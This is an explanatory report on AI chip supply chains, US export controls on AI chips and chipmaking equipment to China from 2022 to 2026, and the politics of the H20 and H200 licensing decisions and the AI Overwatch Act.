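# Export controls, industrial policy and the division of AI supply chains

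## How AI supply chains work and how governments control them

An AI supply chain is the series of businesses that produce a working AI model and provide access to it. It includes chip designers, the makers of chip-printing machines, chip factories, memory suppliers, data centre owners, and the developers who train models and sell access to them. A few suppliers in a few countries dominate most stages, so the governments of those countries can influence who else builds or uses advanced AI. They do this mainly through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to named buyers, without a government licence. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's purchases of AI chips, and China has restricted exports of minerals. In June 2026, the United States extended its licensing requirements to two AI models made by the American company Anthropic.

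### From a chip design to a model on the internet

Nvidia, a California company that owns no chip factories, designs most AI chips. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) were first used to draw images for video games but also proved suited to AI. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. Its share of the chips in use is probably lower, because some of the largest buyers also design their own. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Google held more computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its in-house processors.

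Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which leading factories use for the finest layers of a chip. American and Japanese companies supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. Lithography also limits the size of a chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chips have grown close to the largest area a machine can expose in one step, and that its designs since 2024 have therefore joined separate pieces of silicon into one processor.

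Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China 5.4 percent. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips made on old processes, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44 percent this year under a wider definition that also counts companies that make their own chips. TSMC does have rivals in the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both brought products made with the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Nvidia could not easily move its orders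 to them, because TSMC makes Nvidia's recent chips on processes tailored to those chips.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix of South Korea held half of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung held a third, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by SamMobile (2026). Most of the rest belongs to Micron, an American company. Samsung had only 15 percent a year earlier, so positions can change quickly. CXMT of China, a newcomer, is also growing in ordinary DRAM, which manufacturers use to build HBM stacks. Its DRAM share rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

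Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC also leads in this step, with a technique called CoWoS, and Zeng reports that it has raised its monthly CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers. According to SemiMedia, orders that TSMC cannot take go to ASE and SPIL, which are also Taiwanese. An AI chip designed in California therefore usually depends on Taiwan for both fabrication and packaging.

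The finished chips go into data centres, where operators wire thousands of them together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that world capacity had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, now used as a standard unit of computing power. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch AI warns that its chip figures are estimates, often with significant uncertainty, because companies seldom disclose sales. The concentration is greater by country. The United States and China account for about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by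 necessity?* (2026).

The last stage is the model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains it, keeps the weights (the numbers set during training) on servers it owns or rents, and sells access over the internet. A customer in Nairobi or Warsaw sends a question and gets an answer but never holds the model, so the seller or the seller's government can end the service within days, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress. But if the developer publishes the weights, as with open-weight models, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, given enough chips.

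### Why the same chips matter twice

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. It matters more to governments because developers need it repeatedly, first for training, which adjusts a model's weights using a vast body of text, and then every time somebody uses the model. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU does thousands of these multiplications at the same time, which is why it replaced the ordinary processor for this work.

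A common rule of thumb gives the scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running the model takes about two per weight for each token it handles. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text then needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, training the model would take nearly 500 years on one chip and about 17 days on 10,000 chips. Once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens for users, three times the length of the training text, running it has used as much compute as training it did. A popular service can process more than that.

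Chips are not improving fast enough to meet this demand on their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, and cite estimates that the computing needs of large models double every six to ten months. Developers fill the gap by buying more chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. Memory has improved more slowly than processors, with capacity and bandwidth doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Slow memory leaves processors waiting for data, so a government can limit the performance of AI chips by restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even if it doesn't restrict the processors.

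The same chips can be used to train new AI models, serve users and run research experiments, so a country short of chips has to choose between these uses. A government that restricts chip exports cannot decide which use is cut back, and a chip sold to run a hospital's chatbot can in principle be used for training.

### What governments want

Economic nationalism is the view that a state should direct economic activity towards its own strength and independence, and should judge trade by what the nation gains or loses relative to others. Industrial policy is the use of subsidies, tax breaks, tariffs, cheap loans or government purchases to build up chosen industries. A government can subsidise a chip factory out of economic nationalism, or because a poor region needs jobs. Nationalisation is when a state takes ownership of a company or an industry from private owners. A minority shareholding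 gives the state less control, but can still give it influence over what the company does.

Governments use these tools to gain security, a lead over rivals, jobs and bargaining power, and officials often claim several of these aims at once. Security can mean denying chips to a rival's armed forces or making sure that a country's own supply survives a war over Taiwan. A lead is relative, so a government can seek one by slowing rivals as well as by speeding up its own progress. Creating jobs calls for factories at home and as many foreign customers as possible. Bargaining power can conflict with security, because it requires a government to be willing to lift a restriction in exchange for something else. If a chip is too dangerous for a rival to have, a government should not offer to sell it to settle an unrelated trade dispute.

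Fishman, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, shows that these aims can require opposite policies. To deter China from invading Taiwan by threatening to cut off technology, Washington should sell China a great deal of it now and hold the cutoff in reserve, whereas to make China less able to invade, it should cut off sales today. Fishman finds both views inside the Trump administration, where one camp wanted tighter controls to slow China's AI and another wanted China "addicted" to American chips. Each position is coherent, but a policy that alternates between them loses sales without preserving the threat.

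### Chokepoints, panopticons and the way out

The standard theory of this kind of power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that states can use economic networks to coerce others, contrary to an older liberal view that trade makes countries depend on one another, so coercion hurts everyone and is seldom worthwhile. New members of a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, because the other users are there, central systems are cheaper to run, and firms at the centre learn faster. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a position in a network that an actor can exploit for bargaining advantage over others.

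Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can exploit a network hub. It can cut an adversary off from the hub or penalise the adversary for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. Both require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give it orders. Their two cases, SWIFT and the internet, differ in whether those institutions existed. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, gave the United States and its allies both effects, as long as the allies agreed. On the internet, American agencies could collect data on a huge scale, but the government had only the panopticon effect because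 no law let it make American internet firms shut other countries out.

Chips fit this theory well, though not perfectly. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only in passing. SWIFT is hard to leave because everyone else uses it, whereas TSMC and ASML owe their position more to capital costs and decades of accumulated skill. Chip hubs are also spread across several countries, so the theory implies that their governments must act together. Export controls also have a modest panopticon effect, because a company applying for an export licence must tell the government who is buying and what for.

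In Fishman's account, a dominant position is a chokepoint only if it meets three conditions. The controlling country, or a group of close allies, must hold a near-monopoly, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and a cut-off must hurt the target far more than the country imposing it. Medical masks failed the second condition in 2020. China supplied about three-quarters of American mask imports, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. AI chips meet the second condition much better, because a new factory takes years to build and the skills take longer to develop. It is less clear whether they meet the third, because American companies lose sales when Washington blocks chip exports.

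Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them than staying, and that each use of a chokepoint makes leaving more attractive. Their example is ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. When the United States moved to exclude it from global supply chains, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Countries that are not targeted also take precautions. Fishman traces China's cross-border payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions, to the sanctions that the United States imposed on Russia in 2014. He reads the system as insurance that China could scale up in a crisis, not as a replacement for the dollar. Departures by allies would be the most dangerous, because allies control hubs themselves or could plausibly build alternatives.

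How fast this happens is less certain. In the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose. Fishman argues that this was because the euro, the pound and the yen looked just as exposed, so there was no better currency to switch to. The same reasoning suggests that joint controls on chipmaking equipment should drive away fewer customers than American controls alone, which leave foreign suppliers free to take the sales. But joint controls don't stop a target from building its own industry. Fishman also warns against tightening restrictions in small steps, because the target adapts between them.

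### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules make up the Export Administration Regulations. Congress does not have to vote on each change, so the rules can change quickly when a new administration takes office or after a summit.

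An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code and the reasons for controlling it. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. BIS measures these chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, about the same as the H100. The exporter then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country and not for another, and looks for exceptions.

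Export controls can depend on the buyer and the use, even when the item is ordinary. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may send controlled items only with a licence. The list had about 715 Chinese entries in July 2024. A listing can extend the licence requirement to goods that would otherwise not need one. It does not stop Americans from buying the listed organisation's products.

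If a licence is necessary, BIS reviews the application with other departments, including Defense and State. They judge applications for some goods case by case, but for others the rules set a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In practice this is close to a ban, but the government can still approve a licence, and that discretion is useful in negotiations.

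Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so US export controls would have limited reach if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, which makes it with American equipment and software. If the rule covers both the chip and its destination or buyer, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States. A separate provision covers foreign goods that contain more than a minimal amount of controlled American parts.

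The foreign direct product rule gives the US government jurisdiction, in Farrell and Newman's sense, over a hub of factories across the Pacific. That jurisdiction lasts only as long as the factories need American tools, which gives China, and perhaps eventually other countries, a reason to replace those tools. The rule also covers goods more easily than services. A company that rents chips in a foreign data centre over the internet does not import them. The regulations also generally exclude published software and information, which is an important exclusion when developers release their model weights for free.

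## US limits on AI chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS published the first US rule that restricted AI chips according to their speed. China was the main target. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 and April 2025, the Trump administration loosened them in July 2025 and January 2026, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to writing stricter limits into law. Nvidia designed new chips to comply with the first two rules. Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has also discouraged or blocked purchases of chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell.

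### The first thresholds

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP, and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Both matter for training a large model, because thousands of chips share the work and repeatedly exchange results, so slow links leave fast processors idle.

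Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip before the H100, was just over the processing threshold and exactly at the link-speed threshold. It performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged, and sold the result to China as the A800. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 kept the H100's full processing speed, which was more than three times the threshold.

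Slower links between chips made training less efficient, but good engineering could recover part of the loss. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models surprised American competitors in January 2025, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the processors busy while data was in transit. The US ban on H800 sales to China had by then been in force for more than a year. Because chips last for years, Chinese companies could keep using the H800s they had bought during the roughly seven months in 2023 when sales were allowed.

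### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed test, so slowing the links no longer helped. It based the new rule on total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. One step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts this as two operations. Chipmakers' published speeds normally count both operations already, so there is no need to double them. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result applies. BIS also disregards a common shortcut in which a chip skips zeros and so doubles its advertised speed. For the H100, the calculation is

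989 × 16 = about 15,800.

A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for export to China, with a presumption of denial. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so the new rule ended its sales.

A manufacturer could have evaded a limit on TPP alone by dividing the H100's design into eight smaller chips, each with a TPP of just under 2,000, which a buyer could reconnect in a data centre. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Dividing it into eight would reduce TPP and area by the same factor, leaving the density unchanged. The 2023 rule gave its strictest treatment to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would have covered all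 eight chips.

Below this tier BIS set another, for chips that a company could export to China if it notified BIS in advance and BIS did not object. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of this tier as well. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

148 × 16 = about 2,370,

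just under the 2,400 line. Nvidia built it on a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, which gives a density of 2,370 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 therefore had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed. But neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, and there Nvidia made the H20 better than the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
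|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poor for training but quite good for running models. Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of H20s to Chinese customers and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the chip in 2024, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary. After DeepSeek's success, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more to run its models.

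In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. This restored a limit on data movement that the department had dropped in 2023. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off. In July the department reversed itself and promised licences. Trump defended the reversal in August by calling the H20 "obsolete". That month, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly licensed chips.

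The payment was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging fees for licence applications. The payment also made the security argument for the April restriction harder to believe.

The deal produced little in any case. Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

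### The H200 opening

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so it has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and is also better at inference, the one task the H20 did well. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, remained off limits.

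In January 2026, BIS turned the announcement into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, falls just under that limit. According to the BIS statement in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers for domestic use. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips imported into the United States before export to China.

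TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the testing requirement sends chips bound for China through the United States, where the government can collect the tariff. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, but it gives the government a share of each sale without the direct export charge that made the H20 deal awkward. A court might not accept that distinction.

The volume limit was generous. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that it would allow about 790,000 H200s and 30,000 MI325Xs. The think tank starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025, assumes that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went into US data centres, then halves the result. Nvidia and AMD don't publish these numbers, so the think tank says the total could be up to one million.

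The supply condition is harder to enforce. A company applying for a licence must certify that the sale will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users. Nvidia knows its own orders, but it does not know what TSMC would otherwise make for Google or Apple, and the rule contains no method for working this out.

### What reached China

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved chips were about a quarter of those requested and, if the Institute for Progress estimate is right, close to the most the volume limit would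 allow.

The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together account for 31 percent of the approved chips. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done a serious security review. The department answered that its licensing follows the January rule. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon listed some recipients only after the department had approved their licences. This only partly defends the approvals, since a company's military ties may well predate its listing.

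Most of the approved chips probably never arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. In August Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products.

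Nvidia's sales to China of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The sales had made up only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

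Nvidia has not disclosed how many H200s the $2.4 billion represents. At the reported price for Chinese customers of about $27,000 a chip, it would be roughly 89,000 chips if all the revenue came from H200s, a tenth of the number approved by May. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Hong Kong chips would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in its $2.4 billion. Legal deliveries to mainland China were therefore probably in the tens of thousands, or not far above 100,000.

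### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China is that customers who build on its chips find it hard to leave. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's own programming tools, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. Each sale also takes an order away from Huawei, which needs revenue and demanding customers to improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called China a $50 billion AI market and argues that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He accepts some limits, and told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

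Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that sales can hold China back. He believes that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, that this will take many years, and that American chips would give China "a big boost during that time". Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

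The disagreement depends partly on how good Huawei's AI systems already are. White House officials who supported the H200 decision had reportedly concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as an Nvidia system built from Blackwell chips, and that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged this in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arguing that Huawei gets such results by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. CloudMatrix uses 384 processors, more than five times the 72 in the Nvidia system. Huawei can build a powerful machine this way, but if it cannot make enough chips, matching the performance of individual Nvidia systems does little to increase China's total supply of computing power.

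Beijing's behaviour is better evidence about China's dependence on US chips than either side's forecast, and it mostly counts against Nvidia's. Brookings argues that Chinese officials will accept somewhat weaker AI models for now in order to build a strong chip industry. It compares this with China's decision to keep Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, became competitive, even though merchants had worse service in the meantime. Washington gave officials a second reason to favour domestic chips when it cut off the H20, which Chinese companies were already using. Brookings also thinks that Chinese developers can increasingly manage with domestic chips, and that Beijing cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model.

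Brookings wrote in June 2026 that US companies had "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales there soon made that claim outdated. Chinese companies' requests for 3.4 million chips also show that they wanted American hardware badly, but their government decided how many they could buy. By letting in a limited number of H200s, Beijing can relieve the worst shortages while keeping most of the market for Huawei. Nvidia's strategy can work only if China buys enough chips to become dependent on them, which Beijing has so far refused to do.

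The original controls may still have been unwise. Huang's claim that bans help Huawei may well have been right in 2022, when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Beijing was not keeping Nvidia's chips out. By 2026 Beijing was itself protecting Huawei, so lifting the US restrictions could no longer expose it to full competition.

### What an H200 for China costs the United States

Critics also argue that sales to China use up computing power that American companies need. The Institute for Progress estimates that, at the highest volume the January rule might permit, Chinese developers would receive about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026.

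Whether H200 exports to China would leave fewer chips for US buyers depends on whether Nvidia sells old chips or makes new ones. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and US buyers seemed to have lost interest in them. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The Institute for Progress finds only weak public evidence that exporting the unsold stock would deprive Americans of chips. Some US buyers might have wanted H200s at the Chinese price of $27,000, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, but large customers negotiate private discounts and may already have been paying less.

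New H200 production, by contrast, uses scarce inputs that better chips also need. TSMC reported that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity. The H200 uses an older process, but TSMC says that 85 to 90 percent of the tools are the same, so it can convert older lines. The memory makers had sold their entire HBM output for 2026. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its newest chips, the Vera Rubin series, while it waited for Beijing to approve H200 imports. This suggests that making H200s does reduce the supply of better chips.

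The report calculates the loss from memory. An H200 needs six stacks of a type of HBM called HBM3e, and a B200 needs eight stacks of the same type. Making 100,000 H200s therefore uses 600,000 stacks, enough for

600,000 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s.

The B200 is much faster, with a TPP of about 36,000 against 15,800, so for each unit of processing that China gains, American customers lose

0.75 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 1.7 units.

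The Institute for Progress describes this estimate as a maximum because it assumes a completely fixed supply of HBM3e, so that every stack used in an H200 leaves one fewer for B200s. If memory makers can expand production in response to Chinese orders, the loss is smaller. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly half in 2026, but mostly for the next type, HBM4, which the B200 does not use. The assumption of fixed supply was probably close to true in the short run and less so over a year or two.

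The ratio also changes if something other than memory is the bottleneck. A B200 contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the one in an H200. If wafers were the scarce input, 100,000 H200s would displace roughly 50,000 B200s. America would then lose about 1.1 units for each unit China gained, so its loss would still be slightly larger than China's gain.

Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March. Based on the memory they required, these could have delayed as many as 187,500 B200s. The chips approved by May were slightly fewer than the roughly 950,000 H200s that Nvidia would then have had in stock, so it could have filled those licences without making any more. The supply argument is therefore a strong objection to new production for China but a weak one to selling existing stock. Critics who want to stop both have to rely on arguments about how China would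 use the chips. Hundreds of thousands of the chips ended up waiting in Hong Kong, where neither country was using them.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

In 2025, before the H200 decision, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let US companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could send them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that persuaded Congress to drop the act from that year's defence bill. On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. It would let Congress review chip exports as it reviews arms sales, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026).

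*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), offered in June, would divide data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need a licence. They include chips above the thresholds in the 2023 rule, which are a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or a lower TPP combined with high density. They also include chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, such as the H20. "Restricted" chips would be banned outright. They include chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200. The H200 and MI325X are just below that threshold.

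The June text also bans any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds the 2023 thresholds. A company could no longer sell such a chip to China in the way the January rule allowed for the H200. It could still design a slower chip below those thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H20, but the memory limit would probably mean that chip needed a licence.

Under the bill, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence for covered chips at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer would not support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly, and that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips or high-bandwidth memory to Americans. It would be difficult for BIS to certify either honestly for a large Chinese technology company in the current market. Congress could block a sale only by enacting a joint resolution,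 which the president can veto, and it has never stopped an arms sale this way. The bill's fixed limits and certifications would probably restrain an administration more than Congress's power to block sales.

Mast's version would also cancel existing licences and pause new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. That would have ended the H200 approvals at once. Congress may have changed any of these terms since June.

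Accounts differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. The January version banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban in November as permanent, while the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote in early December that it would last at least 18 months. Both descriptions could be right if the revised ban resembles the one in the June text, which has no end date but lets BIS change the technical limits from two years after it submits the strategy. With a shorter wait, the ban would have no end date but BIS could adjust it after 18 months. This explanation is a guess until Congress publishes the final text.

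The AI Overwatch Act could become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. The Senate added it to its version of the defence bill in July 2026. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove or change the chip provisions, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips.

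Their position weakened in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill. The White House did not endorse the AI Overwatch Act, but it contributed language on Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

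On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bill to the final defence package, Eastland reports. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The package also includes the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips abroad. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so he is less likely to veto the package over the ban itself than over the limits on his freedom to license the H200. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December 2026, it had not released or voted on the final text of this one.

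## Chipmaking equipment and China's own chip industry

Limits on AI chip sales matter less if Chinese companies can make good chips in large numbers themselves. The machines they need mostly come from five companies: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. The US government has restricted sales of these machines to China since 2022, with partial help from the Dutch and Japanese governments, and Congress may soon press both to go further. China has subsidised its own toolmakers, which now compete well in several steps of chipmaking but remain far behind in lithography.

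### Why lithography is the chokepoint

The finest lines a lithography machine can print depend on the light and the optics:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process, and physics keeps it from falling below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a film of water above the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The limit for these "immersion" machines is therefore

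0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = about 36 nanometres,

and in practice they reach 38. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres, and in practice the machines reach 13.

The finest wires in a "7-nanometre" chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, and the "7" is a marketing label. An EUV machine can print these wires in one exposure, but a factory using an immersion machine has to print some of the lines first and then others in the gaps, with extra etching and coating steps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with this technique, called multipatterning, in 2018, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses it for Huawei's AI chips today.

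Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. In a hypothetical case where every exposure spoils 1 percent of the chips, 74 percent still work after 30 exposures, but only 40 percent do after 90. SMIC faces this kind of problem. The yield, or share of usable chips on a wafer, is about 40 percent for advanced chips made with older machines, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At half the yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each wafer also costs more to process. These problems become increasingly hard to manage below 7 nanometres, as TrendForce (2025) notes. SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips, apparently without a viable yield.

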